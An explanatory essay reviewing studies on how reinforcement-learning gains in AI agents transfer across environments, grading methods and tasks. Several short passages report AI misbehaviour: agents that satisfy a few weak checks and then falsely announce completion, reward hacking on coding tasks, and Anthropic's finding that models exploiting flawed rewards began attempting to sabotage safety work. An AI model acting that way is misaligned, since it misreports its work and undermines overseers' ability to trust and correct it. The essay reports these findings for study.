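| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
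|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

The larger model gained an average of 41 points in the environment it was trained in and 3.4 points in the other four. The smaller model gained an average of 51 and 3.3 points, respectively. Of the 40 results in unfamiliar environments, 28 were gains and 12 were losses.

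The largest gain, 18.5 points, was in WebShop after training in SearchQA. Both environments have a search command and return long, structured pages. Before training, the agent tended to paste the whole shopping instruction into the search box. After training, it searched for the key details and picked them out of the results. But training in WebShop added only 2.1 points in SearchQA, perhaps because the agent can search for the features given in a shopping instruction, whereas a hard factual question often requires rewording the search several times. An agent trained in ALFWorld struggled with this rewording and repeated nearly identical searches until it failed.

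The worst result was the larger model's fall from 28.6 to 10.3 on WebShop after training in BabyAI. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the agent's learned dependence on BabyAI's list of valid actions. That may be part of it, but the smaller model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training. They attribute the poor transfer to ALFWorld and SearchQA to strict checking of actions and sparse feedback (ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens." for every invalid action). But TextCraft also checks actions strictly and gives all-or-nothing rewards, and both models improved there regardless of the training environment. Five environments that differ in so many ways are too few to isolate the cause.

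### One environment after another

Xi and colleagues then trained the larger model on all 20 ordered pairs of environments, one environment after the other. Training in the second environment lowered the score in the first by only 2.0 points on average. The biggest loss was 9.3 points, in TextCraft after training in SearchQA. This fits the earlier finding that RL tends to preserve old abilities.

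In Xi and colleagues' detailed results, agents trained in one environment and then a second did worse in the second than agents trained only there in 15 of the 20 pairs, and by 2.3 points on average across all 20. The paper nevertheless reports that the agents with earlier training matched or exceeded the others. The earlier training may have left the agents with habits they had to unlearn, or the differences may partly be noise.

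In the same results, adding a second training environment hardly improved transfer, though some developers expect general ability to emerge from training in far more than two. After training in two environments, the model scored on average 3.8 points above its starting level in the remaining three, compared with 3.4 points in unfamiliar environments after training in just one. The choice and order of environments made more difference. Training in ALFWorld and then SearchQA raised scores in the other three by 15 points on average, while ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered them by 5.

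Training on a random mixture of all five environments gave about the same final performance as training on them in sequence. This result is useful to a developer who knows where an agent will work, but it doesn't show whether training transfers to new environments, because the mixture included all five.

### Which training environments do the least damage?

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) looked for properties of an environment that predict transfer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) or SciWorld (a simulated laboratory) and tested it in the others. RL made the model worse outside its training environment in 16 of 18 comparisons, so "better transfer" in their paper usually means a smaller loss.

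Their starting models explain part of this. The original Llama almost never succeeded in WebShop, so they first gave it 20 steps of RL there, raising its success rate to 34.4%. The model lost much of this newly learned skill when trained further in other environments, with its WebShop success rate falling to 15.2% after ALFWorld and 15.0% after Sokoban. For SciWorld, which the model still could not do, they prepared a second starting model by SFT on expert demonstrations mixed with the model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop.

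To compare environments, Liu and colleagues had this second model make 128 attempts in each, with a limit of 50 steps. They measured the richness of the state information by the average number of characters in the text the agent reads at each step. For planning complexity they used the average number of steps per attempt, and counted every failure as 50 steps. The last column adds up each trained model's rank in the three environments it was not trained in, so 3 is the best possible score:

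| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps, with failures counted as 50 | Sum of ranks elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

The two environments that are high on both measures rank best. WebShop has long pages but needs less planning, while ALFWorld needs planning but has short descriptions. Realism did not predict transfer. ALFWorld, with its household objects, resembles SciWorld much more than Sokoban does. Yet success in SciWorld fell from 18.0% to 10.0% after training on ALFWorld, and only to 13.0% after training on Sokoban.

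The measure of planning complexity mostly reflects how hard the environment was for this model, because each failed attempt counts as 50 steps. A model that solves half its tasks in 10 steps and fails the rest therefore averages 30. In Sokoban, the starting model succeeded only 14% of the time, so failures contribute about 43 of the 44 steps in its average, and the solved puzzles must have taken around seven steps each. Solved ALFWorld tasks would have taken about 13. These estimates assume that the success rate in the 128 attempts matched the published one. Difficulty may well matter for transfer, but that is a different claim from saying that the length of plans matters.

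When Liu and colleagues doubled the length of Sokoban training, the in-domain gain rose from about 36 to 68 points, more than the gain in ALFWorld, and the model still ranked well in other environments. This suggests that Sokoban training didn't do less damage just because the model learned less from it. But four environments can't establish a general rule, and Liu and colleagues call their evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

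### Irrelevant details and explicit reasoning

Liu and colleagues also changed the amount of information directly. In state randomization, they added irrelevant text, such as a remark that a wall is blue, to what the agent reads in a randomly chosen half of the training attempts. The task, actions and rewards stayed the same. They did this to make the agent search for relevant details instead of relying on the fixed layout of one environment.

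In environments the models were not trained in, success was higher with randomization than without it in 11 of 15 comparisons, and the average difference was 2.8 percentage points. A model trained in WebShop had a success rate in ALFWorld of 25.8% with randomization and 17.0% without it. This was the only comparison in which the randomized model did better than the starting model, which had a success rate of 21.9%. In the others, randomization at best reduced the damage from training. Liu and colleagues describe one form of randomization that inserts a random WebShop page into a household scene, on an imaginary monitor. An agent trained that way would have seen WebShop pages before being tested there, so an improvement in WebShop would not be due to transfer alone.

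Explicit reasoning had larger effects. In the main runs, the model wrote out its reasoning before each action. When Liu and colleagues turned this off, success in other environments fell in 13 of 17 comparisons, sometimes sharply. After ALFWorld training, one model succeeded in WebShop 30.5% of the time with reasoning and 1.0% without. The other starting model, when trained and tested in ALFWorld, did slightly better without reasoning (77%) than with it (73%). A developer who tested only in the training environment might therefore conclude that reasoning did not help.

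A plausible interpretation is that a model can memorise which action suits a familiar screen but has to work out what to do on an unfamiliar one. However, the models without reasoning did not reason in either training or the test, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from reasoning during training and how much from reasoning during the test.

The SFT before RL made performance more stable in the environments it covered and less stable in Sokoban, which it did not cover. After RL in WebShop, the first starting model's success rate in Sokoban was almost unchanged (12.5% before, 12.8% after), while the second model's fell from 14.1% to 9.0%.

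Both studies use WebShop and ALFWorld, but some of their results are opposite. Training in ALFWorld raised WebShop scores for both of Xi and colleagues' models but more than halved success there for Liu and colleagues' first model. The models come from different families and differ in their recent exposure to WebShop. Liu and colleagues' version of ALFWorld also lists the permitted actions at each step, while Xi and colleagues' version does not, so agents can learn different habits in the two versions.

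### A simulated computer shop

The environments above are small and rather artificial. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in an environment more like a real workplace. Corecraft simulates the customer-support desk of an online shop for computer parts, with over 2,500 records, such as customers, orders, products and warranties, and 23 tools for searching or changing them. A task might ask the agent to find out why the parts in an order are incompatible, recommend a replacement and calculate the new price. Experts wrote a list of criteria for each task, and a language model judged the agent's final response against them. The reward in training was the share of criteria met, but a response had to meet all of them to pass in testing.

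They trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, using GRPO and a single pass through 1,000 tasks. On 150 held-out tasks from the same shop, its pass rate rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. Mehta and colleagues also tested it on four outside benchmarks. BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests whether a model calls software tools correctly. τ²-Bench Retail simulates conversations with a shop's customers, and Toolathlon has 108 long tasks that use 32 applications:

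| Test | Before RL (%) | After RL (%) | What it has in common with the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Simple | 91.5 | 93.5 | Calling a tool in the right form |
| BFCL Parallel | 91.0 | 95.5 | Calling several tools at once |
| τ²-Bench Retail | 68.7 | 76.1 | Customer service, database searches, shop policies |
| Toolathlon | 18.8 | 25.6 | Many steps and many tools |

τ²-Bench Retail is a new shop but much the same job. A gain of 7.4 points there is what one would hope for from a worker who moves to a competitor, and it is weak evidence about other occupations. BFCL Parallel is less similar in subject, but it isolates a skill that the agent practised throughout training. The 4.5-point gain halves the error rate, which is valuable, though part of it could come from more consistent formatting.

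Toolathlon is the most distant of these tests, because its tasks include managing servers and grading coursework. The 6.8-point gain amounts to about seven more tasks out of 108. The agent also became more reliable, solving 17.6% of the tasks in all three runs, up from 9.3%. It took an average of 33 turns per task, up from 28. According to Mehta and colleagues, the gains were broadest in categories that resemble Corecraft in structure, such as those that combine data retrieval with constraints. But they publish category scores only for the trained model, so readers cannot calculate the gain in any category.

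Mehta and colleagues attribute the transfer to the environment's quality, diversity and realism. They did not train the same model in a simpler or less realistic shop, so they can't show that any of these properties caused it. Liu and colleagues found no benefit from realism itself. RL in a simpler environment with tools might have helped as much on Toolathlon.

All six authors work at Surge AI, which sells training data and RL environments to AI developers, so they also have a commercial interest in the result.

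Another study, by Surge AI, has the same limitation. The company trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on office-like tasks in 27 categories, involving spreadsheets, calendars, file systems and web browsers. A program graded the final state of each task. The model's single-attempt success rate rose by 17.3 points on held-out tasks from the same collection, 9.6 on Toolathlon, 5.3 on τ²-Bench and 3.5 on BFCL-V4.

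These gains come from SFT and RL together, so they don't measure what RL alone contributed. The training collection is also probably close to the main test by design. Surge AI calls it "Enterprise Agents: Toolathlon", after the outside benchmark on which it reports the largest gain, and the two have the same kind of tools and tasks of similar length. The company states that the benchmark's tasks were not in the training data and played no part in tuning, which would rule out memorised answers but not an advantage from training on similar tasks.

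Its comparison of the agent's behaviour at different stages of training is more informative about RL. In one task, the agent had to read four library reports, check them against a catalogue and write a file of changes. The original model and the SFT-only model collected the right evidence but never wrote the file. The model also trained with RL wrote the file and checked its contents. The other two models evidently had the skills to do this, and the habit of finishing a job could help in almost any office environment.

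### Better checks for terminal agents

Terminal agents work by typing commands into a computer. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated thousands of artificial terminal tasks and used them for RL. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) started from an earlier version of that collection and found that over 60% of its tasks had at least one defect, such as a check that accepted wrong solutions. Their recipe, RIVER, removes these tasks and any that GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, failed twice. This left about 3,500 tasks, less than 30% of the original number.

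RIVER also penalises an agent for repeating itself. The training program compares each turn with the earlier ones using Jaccard similarity, the number of items two texts share divided by the number of distinct items across both. If both the command and the computer's response score above 0.8 against an earlier turn, the program subtracts 0.05 from the advantage of the repeated turn's tokens.

Yao and colleagues report that, for models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, RL gains were on average 106% larger with the filtered collection than with the full one on one terminal benchmark, and 30% larger on another. These percentages compare gains, not final scores. If the full collection raised a score from 50 to 60 and the filtered one raised it from 50 to 70, the gain would be 100% larger but the final score only a sixth higher. In a separate experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, the average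 score on four terminal benchmarks rose from 5.7 to 12.5 after SFT and to 19.4 after RL with RIVER. The best earlier open model of that size scored 17.8.

Ivison and colleagues have since revised their collection in response. They used a language model to flag tasks whose checks were too weak to enforce a correct solution, which came to 76.4% of the collection, and repaired tasks where they could. Training a 9-billion-parameter model on the unrepaired tasks raised its score on Terminal-Bench Lite from 49.4 to 59.8, and training on the repaired ones raised it to 65.6. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, the difference between the two versions was 2.3 points, which is within the noise. Two groups have now found, using different fixes, that accurate checks improve performance on tasks outside the training set.

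Poor checks can even make transfer negative. In an early experiment, Yao and colleagues used a different set of tasks and gave partial credit for passing some of the checks. The agent's training reward and its score on similar held-out tasks rose, but its performance on outside benchmarks fell. It had learned to satisfy a few checks and then announce it was done. Starting from a model with broader SFT avoided the problem. Surge AI, by contrast, found partial credit necessary. With all-or-nothing rewards, only 16.8% of its tasks gave the model any reward in four attempts, compared with 82.7% with partial credit.

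Yao and colleagues explain these results by distinguishing skills from behaviours. A skill is the ability to carry out one step, such as installing a package. A behaviour is a pattern across steps, such as looking around before acting or abandoning a failed approach. They hypothesise that pretraining and SFT supply the skills, and that RL mainly shapes the behaviours that combine them.

A statistical model used 12 features of an agent's behaviour to predict which attempts had succeeded. After RL, it ranked a random success above a random failure 74% of the time. When the model used a list of the skills that appeared in each attempt instead, the figure was about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is consistent with the hypothesis, but a behaviour can accompany success without causing it. For example, agents that checked their work before finishing succeeded more often, but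 when Yao and colleagues rewarded checking, the agents checked more and scored no better. Penalising repetition did raise scores.

### What has to match, and what has to vary

Ivison and colleagues also come close to isolating the effect of the interface. They ran the same Terminal-Bench Lite tasks with four harnesses, the programs that pass a model's commands to the computer and return the results:

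| Harness | Before RL | After RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one used in training | 49.4 | 65.6 | 16.2 |
| OpenHands | 29.0 | 42.7 | 13.7 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 44.9 | 57.8 | 12.9 |
| Terminus-2 | 37.9 | 46.1 | 8.2 |

The trained model kept most of its gain in two of the new harnesses and half of it in Terminus-2, which makes the agent send raw keystrokes. Training can also improve performance in another subject when the interface is familiar. On AIME mathematics problems in the training harness, the trained model scored 93.3%, compared with 72.2% for the starting model. It had learned to use the terminal for geometry, a benefit it would lose without a terminal.

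Across these studies, gains transfer best when the new environment has a similar interface or makes similar demands. SearchQA and WebShop both reward good searches, and the two retail simulations both require an agent to look up records and apply a shop's policies. Similar subject matter predicts transfer less reliably, as the losses between ALFWorld and SciWorld show.

Variety in training also helps, but Yao and colleagues found this benefit only for variety in the SFT data. They compared two SFT sets of 13,600 examples each, one narrow and one covering many kinds of skill. The resulting models performed about equally well before RL, but the one with broader SFT did substantially better after it. Cutting the number of task categories in the RL stage from eight to four did not lower overall performance, and performance did not drop significantly even in the omitted categories.

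Ivison and colleagues' comparison of training collections supports the same conclusion. They measured how evenly each collection covers nine categories of task, on a scale where 1 means perfectly even. Training on their own collection, which scores 0.997 for evenness, gave the best result on Terminal-Bench 2.1, at 29.6. Training on SWE-Smith, in which 95% of tasks are software engineering, still gave 27.3, although its evenness is only 0.146. TerminalTraj is more even (0.363), but training on it lowered the model's result from 20.5 to 15.9. Variety seems to matter most while a model is still acquiring skills. Once it has them, a narrower set of tasks with reliable checks can teach it to use them on other terminal tasks.

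## From tasks with checkable answers to open-ended ones

A program can run the tests for a terminal task, though the tests can be flawed. For much paid work, nobody could write such tests. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or each line of a formal proof, but not whether a memo advising a bakery chain to expand into Poland gives good advice. There is no correct memo to compare it with, competent people would disagree about it, and the results of following it would take years to appear.

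The same piece of work can have to meet both a checkable standard and one that requires judgement. Tests can show whether a function returns the right values, but someone has to judge whether another programmer will understand it next year. Software maintainers sometimes reject code that passes every test.

In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Helen Toner asks where else developers can grade answers automatically, beyond mathematics and coding, and how much the gains in graded areas spill over into other tasks. Either broader grading or strong spillover could be enough to improve models on open-ended tasks. For example, a developer could improve a model's strategy memos by training on them directly, if it can score them well, or by training on other tasks, if the gains spill over enough.

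### Scoring work without an answer key

The reward model in RLHF usually gives each answer a score $r$, and training on human comparisons fits the scores so that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

matches the human choices. An answer that scores one point more than another should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points more should win 88%. The score reflects whatever the raters liked, which may include length, confidence and tidy formatting as well as substance. If the raters couldn't check citations, the reward model has little basis for penalising false ones.

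A rubric splits the judgement into separate criteria. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora et al., 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's training data. A user is writing a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease and can't find a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier. The rubric has four criteria: a clear retraction, no invented citations, a summary that separates the evidence on Crohn's disease from that on ulcerative colitis, and only claims the user could check. Graders can apply these criteria more consistently than they can judge overall quality. But a rubric covers only what its author thought of, and a grader who doesn't know the evidence on ulcerative colitis could pass a response on all four criteria even if it gets that evidence wrong.

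A third option is to have a language model judge the answers, either against a rubric or by comparing them in pairs. The result then depends on the judge. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin et al.) compared a trained model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The trained model's win rate was 61.2% when Qwen2-72B-Instruct was the judge, but 21.9% when Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the same answers. The two judges agreed on which of the trained models was best, so such scores are more useful for ranking models than for measuring how good any of them is.

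Model graders can also extend answer checking to new subjects. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), from Tencent AI Lab and Soochow University, describes training a 7-billion-parameter model to score free-form answers in subjects including medicine, psychology, economics and education. The paper reports that models trained with RL on these scores outperformed much larger open models. This brings more exam-like questions into the training distribution, but answering them is still very different from open-ended work such as writing a memo about Poland.

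### Varying the prompts and the reward separately

Developers usually pair mathematics with an answer check and conversation with a reward model, so comparing the two can't show whether a difference in results comes from the prompts or the reward. Yin and colleagues varied the prompts and the reward separately. Most of their runs trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model that had not been fine-tuned, for 15 passes through 5,000 prompts with the same version of PPO.

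The prompts came from three collections: competition mathematics, web questions with known answers (mostly in science and engineering, with some in business and history), and open-ended chat, such as a request for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics. The reward came either from an answer check or from an 8-billion-parameter reward model that was not given the correct answers. Chat prompts have no correct answer, so only the reward model could score the responses to them.

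The scores in the table are percentages. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are conversation benchmarks in which the Qwen judge compares each response with one from an older GPT-4 model. The AlpacaEval 2 score includes a correction for length.

| Training prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
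| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

What the model trained on and how its answers were scored made little difference to its results in mathematics and programming. Chat training did produce slightly lower scores than mathematics training on the hardest competition problems (11.7% against 14.3% on three years of the AIME) and on MBPP (56.4% against 61.1%). A run with only about 1,000 chat prompts scored 76.4% on MATH-500 and 83.5% on HumanEval.

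The runs differed widely in conversation. The run with mathematics prompts and an answer check scored 27.2% on AlpacaEval after five passes and improved little after that, ending at 29.9%. The run with chat prompts and the reward model scored 42.4% after five passes and 61.2% after 15. More checkable data did not seem to help. General-Reasoner-4B, which another group trained from the same base model on about 230,000 web questions with an answer check, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval and 65.0% on Arena-Hard.

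The reward model alone didn't produce the large gains either. It added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval when it replaced the answer check on mathematics prompts, but 12.7 when used on web questions. The reward model may give similar scores to two correct solutions to a competition problem, whereas correct answers to a question about trade policy can differ a good deal in how well they explain it.

Yin and colleagues argue that the gains in mathematics reflect better reasoning. On MATH-500, only 1.8% of answers had sound reasoning but a faulty format before training, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to between 19.6% and 21.6% after it. However, they count endlessly repeated text as a reasoning error, so part of the fall may come from the model learning to finish its answers. A similar change did occur on Arena-Hard, where the share of responses that ran into the length limit fell from a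 quarter to 3.2% after mathematics training with an answer check.

The programming gains look more doubtful. Before training, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 32.9% on HumanEval, well below the 58.5% of the model half its size, though it surely knew at least as much Python. On MBPP, just converting wrongly written line breaks raised its score from 9.8% to 43.1%, and the paper uses the higher figure.

Chat training's advantage in conversation is better established, but its size is uncertain. The advantage remained when the scoring discounted length and formatting. With Gemini as the judge, the lead over mathematics training with an answer check shrank from 31.3 to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval and from 15.2 to 7.7 on Arena-Hard. Both benchmarks use requests that a model can answer in about a page, and nobody tests the answers by acting on them.

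A developer can combine the two kinds of training. Training on mathematics with an answer check, then on chat with the reward model, gave 83.2% on MATH-500 and 80.3% on Arena-Hard. This sequence used twice as much training as the single runs, so the comparison with them isn't quite fair.

### Is the spillover under 10%?

The essay *AI in 2025*, an editorial for an annual review of AI safety research, claims that transfer from tasks with a verifier to tasks without one "remains unclear even after two years of trying". Its author thinks that laboratories are mostly adding tasks to the training distribution, and that models are not generalizing very far beyond it.

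A commenter disagreed strongly and suggested asking Claude Opus 4.5 to explain a paper or propose follow-up experiments, arguing that a model with only pretraining surely couldn't do this as well. The author agreed with that point but guessed that the spillover was under 10%, where 100% would mean that unverified tasks improve in full proportion to verified ones. The author also asked for other people's estimates.

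Another commenter guessed that training on olympiad problems would take three to ten times as many samples as direct training to reach the same performance on a nearby task, such as comparing the clarity of two proofs. Needing ten times as many samples can still mean a spillover well above 10%, because learning slows down as samples accumulate. Suppose performance rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in samples, so that 10,000 samples of direct training give 40 points. If indirect training needs ten times as many samples, 10,000 of them have the same effect as 1,000 direct ones and give 30 points, which is a spillover of 75%.

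Claude had been getting better at Pokémon, apparently without training on it. According to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, Anthropic's David Hershey retried the game with each major new model, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first to show "signs of life", as he put it. *AI in 2025* raised the suspicion that laboratories train on any benchmark that people talk about. A commenter replied that a notice on the game's public stream said Claude had never been trained to play any Pokémon game, and its author accepted this.

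Even so, the Pokémon results can't settle the question. The denial doesn't cover training on other video games, or training in reading screens and keeping notes. Newer models also differ in their pretraining, which may include more walkthroughs of the game. Progress in Pokémon is also easy to check, since the game awards badges, so at best it is evidence of transfer to a new environment, like the agent experiments above, and has little bearing on open-ended tasks such as writing strategy memos.

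Undisclosed training data also undermines the estimate of 10%, as its author conceded. If a laboratory scored memos with a rubric during training, its model's improvement at writing them may come entirely from that training and not from spillover.

The experiment by Yin and colleagues avoids this difficulty because they specify the RL data. Simply dividing the gain in conversation by the gain in mathematics doesn't work, since the scales differ so much. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it would give a spillover of 460% (37.7 points on Arena-Hard over 8.2 on MATH-500). A more sensible measure is the share of the gain from direct chat training that mathematics training with an answer check also achieved:

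| Starting model | Arena-Hard before | After mathematics | After chat | Share on Arena-Hard | Share on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 | 71% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 45.6 | 69.0 | 85.1 | 59% | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 26.0 | 27.2 | 45.9 | 6% | 17% |

Training on mathematics made the two raw Qwen models much better at conversation, as one would expect if they were learning to answer properly and stop. The Llama model could already do that, and its conversation improved very little. It is closer to a finished assistant to which a laboratory adds more RL, so a figure near 10% seems reasonable for that case. But this is one small model from one family, and its gain in mathematics was also small, at 3.2 points on MATH-500.

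### Habits that spread

Some commenters on *AI in 2025* suggested that what transfers from RL is working habits. One proposed that models learn to write notes that don't confuse them later, read the documentation before writing code, and run the tests afterwards. Another added that they learn to backtrack when an approach fails. The author found this plausible but remembered people hoping for much more.

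OpenAI has tested whether habits such as honesty carry over. On the company's alignment blog, Jagadeesh and colleagues describe an RL run in which 5% of the training data consisted of conversations designed to reward beneficial traits, and the rest was ordinary RL data. The turmeric exchange is one of these conversations. The traits include admitting uncertainty, accepting correction and avoiding needless risk, and the settings range from health to engineering and law. The baseline started from the same model and used the same amount of computation, but trained only on ordinary RL data.

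The trained model beat the baseline on 44 of 53 evaluations not used in training, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. The evaluations covered deception, reward hacking, health advice and other topics. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

Limiting the trait training to one subject made little difference. A model trained only on conversations about health improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On impossible programming tasks, which test whether a model cheats, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Another version, trained without health or science conversations, still improved on health.

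The gains depended more on the reward than on the conversations used in training. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas training with the trait rewards improved results on seven. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, by contrast, mathematics scores rose whichever reward was used.

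Some of the gain came from declining to answer. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. But among questions that both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. The average gain was 3.6 points on the 16 evaluations drawn from real use of OpenAI's products, compared with 9.1 for the whole set, so the larger figure probably overstates what users would notice.

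The model also solved 30.5% of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, compared with the baseline's 23.4%, which is hard to explain. Careful habits may help with programming, or two training runs may differ by that much by chance. The published error bars reflect variation between samples, so they can't rule out chance differences between runs. Chance differences that large could also have affected some of the alignment scores, although the health-only and no-health runs had results in the same direction as the main run.

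Bad behavior learned in training can also spread to other situations. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models began to misbehave in other ways at about the point in training when they learned to exploit flawed rewards in coding environments. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, the misbehavior included attempts to sabotage safety work. It spread less when the training instructions permitted the exploit. Skill at finding loopholes should transfer whether or not the instructions allow it, so the models seem to have learned something about how to behave as well as how to cheat.

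### Why a disposition might travel further than a skill

A skill such as drafting a contract depends on particular knowledge, whereas a disposition is a preference among things the model can already do, and it comes up in nearly every task. For example, a model can admit that it doesn't know something or make up an answer, whether the subject is medicine or software. If RL mostly makes existing behaviour more or less likely, as the sharpening account holds, dispositions should be among the easiest things for it to change.

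OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) offers a more specific explanation. In pretraining, a model learns the patterns of many types of people, or personas, and narrow training can make one of them more prominent everywhere. Suppose a model answers like a careful person 60% of the time and like a careless one 40%. The careful persona admits a mistake in 90% of cases and the careless one in 20%. If training reweights the personas by how often they earn a reward for admitting mistakes, their relative weights become 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so the careful persona now accounts for 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.08), or about 87%, of answers. If the careful persona cheats on 5% of programming tasks and the careless one on 50%, the rate of cheating falls from 23% to about 11% without any training on programming.

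This only works for traits that tend to occur together. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether models that do well on one alignment evaluation also do well on others, using OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average correlation was 0.107, which is weak but more than chance would produce. We would expect a much higher correlation if a single persona governed all of these behaviours. There may be several loosely related dispositions, and a developer who trains one can't assume that the others will change too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions, about the company's own tests of how alignment generalizes, that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

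The persona account also suggests a limit to transfer. Careful people are more likely to admit that they don't know Polish food regulations, but not much more likely to know them. A model with better habits might therefore write a more honest memo for the bakery chain, with uncertain claims clearly marked, and still give poor advice about Poland.

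## Competitive programming and professional software work

Contest programmers and professional developers both write code, but a program can check almost everything that matters in a contest and only part of what matters at work. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, used this contrast to explain why models do better on tests than in practice. He made the argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025). It has four steps:

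1. Models do very well on hard evaluations.
2. Developers have to choose the tasks for RL, and they choose them partly with those evaluations in mind.
3. Models generalize poorly from the tasks they train on.
4. Scores therefore run ahead of usefulness.

As an example of the shortfall, he describes a model that fixes one bug but introduces another, then brings back the first when the user complains about the second.

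The conclusion depends on both the biased choice of tasks and the poor generalization. Training on tasks that resemble evaluations would do little harm if models generalized well, and poor generalization would matter less if developers trained on a fair sample of real work, because most work would then fall inside the training distribution. Patel inferred that developers could address the problem either by adding environments until the training covers good judgement about a codebase as well as contest problems, or by finding a learning method that transfers more from each environment to other tasks.

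The first step is easy to confirm, at least for contests. The claim about task selection rests on hearsay. Sutskever said he had heard that all the companies have teams producing new environments, and he thought the drift towards evaluations was inadvertent. Some public evidence supports the claim. OpenAI trained one model specifically for a programming olympiad, and Surge AI named a training collection after an outside benchmark. But training tasks and benchmarks can also resemble each other because both imitate the same job.

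Sutskever claims that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". He calls this obvious but offers no measurement, and none of the experiments described so far trained people on the same tasks for comparison. However, his argument requires only that gains outside the training tasks be much smaller than gains on them, which most of those experiments found. He also thought that models' economic impact lagged far behind their scores, but companies' revenue and adoption depend on much besides generalization.

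### Ten thousand hours or a hundred

Sutskever illustrates the argument with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agrees that the second would have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student because developers collect every contest problem they can find and generate more by altering those.

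The first student's practice may have been useful even though the second student had the better career. Suppose a contest score is a student's general ability plus 10 points for every tenfold increase in hours of practice. Then 10,000 hours add 40 points and 100 hours add 20. If both students score 100, the first has an ability of 60 and the second has an ability of 80. Practice harmed neither student, but a high score is weaker evidence of ability when it took long practice to reach. Likewise, a high contest rating is weaker evidence of general ability in a model trained on every available contest problem than in one trained on few.

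The analogy between a model and a student who practises for programming contests helps in interpreting scores, but it is a poor guide to the effects of training. Measuring how another 9,900 hours of practice affects a career would require comparing the same student with and without them. Time also limits a student more, because practising means giving up other studies, whereas a developer with enough computing power can train one model on both contests and software repair.

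Patel asked what the second student had been doing before the 100 hours, and Sutskever answered that the student had talent, which he called the "it" factor. Patel then suggested that pretraining might be like getting 10,000 hours of practice before RL begins, but Sutskever didn't think pretraining had a human counterpart. A pretrained model has already been trained on a great deal of professional code. If RL mostly brings out abilities a model already partly has, contest training might improve its professional work even if it wouldn't help a student who had only ever seen contests.

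### What a contest leaves out

The two kinds of work differ in at least six ways:

| Feature | Competitive programming | Professional software work |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The problem states the input, the output and the limits on time and memory | A request may be vague, and finding out what the user wants is part of the job |
| Length | Minutes to hours (the international olympiad allows ten hours for six problems) | Minutes to months |
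| Existing code | None | A change has to fit into thousands or millions of lines |
| Automatic check | A full set of tests decides the result | Tests cover part of the behaviour, and somebody has to write them |
| Maintainability | Nobody has to read the program again | Other developers will have to understand and change it |
| Other people | Only competitors | Users, reviewers and colleagues, who may want different things |

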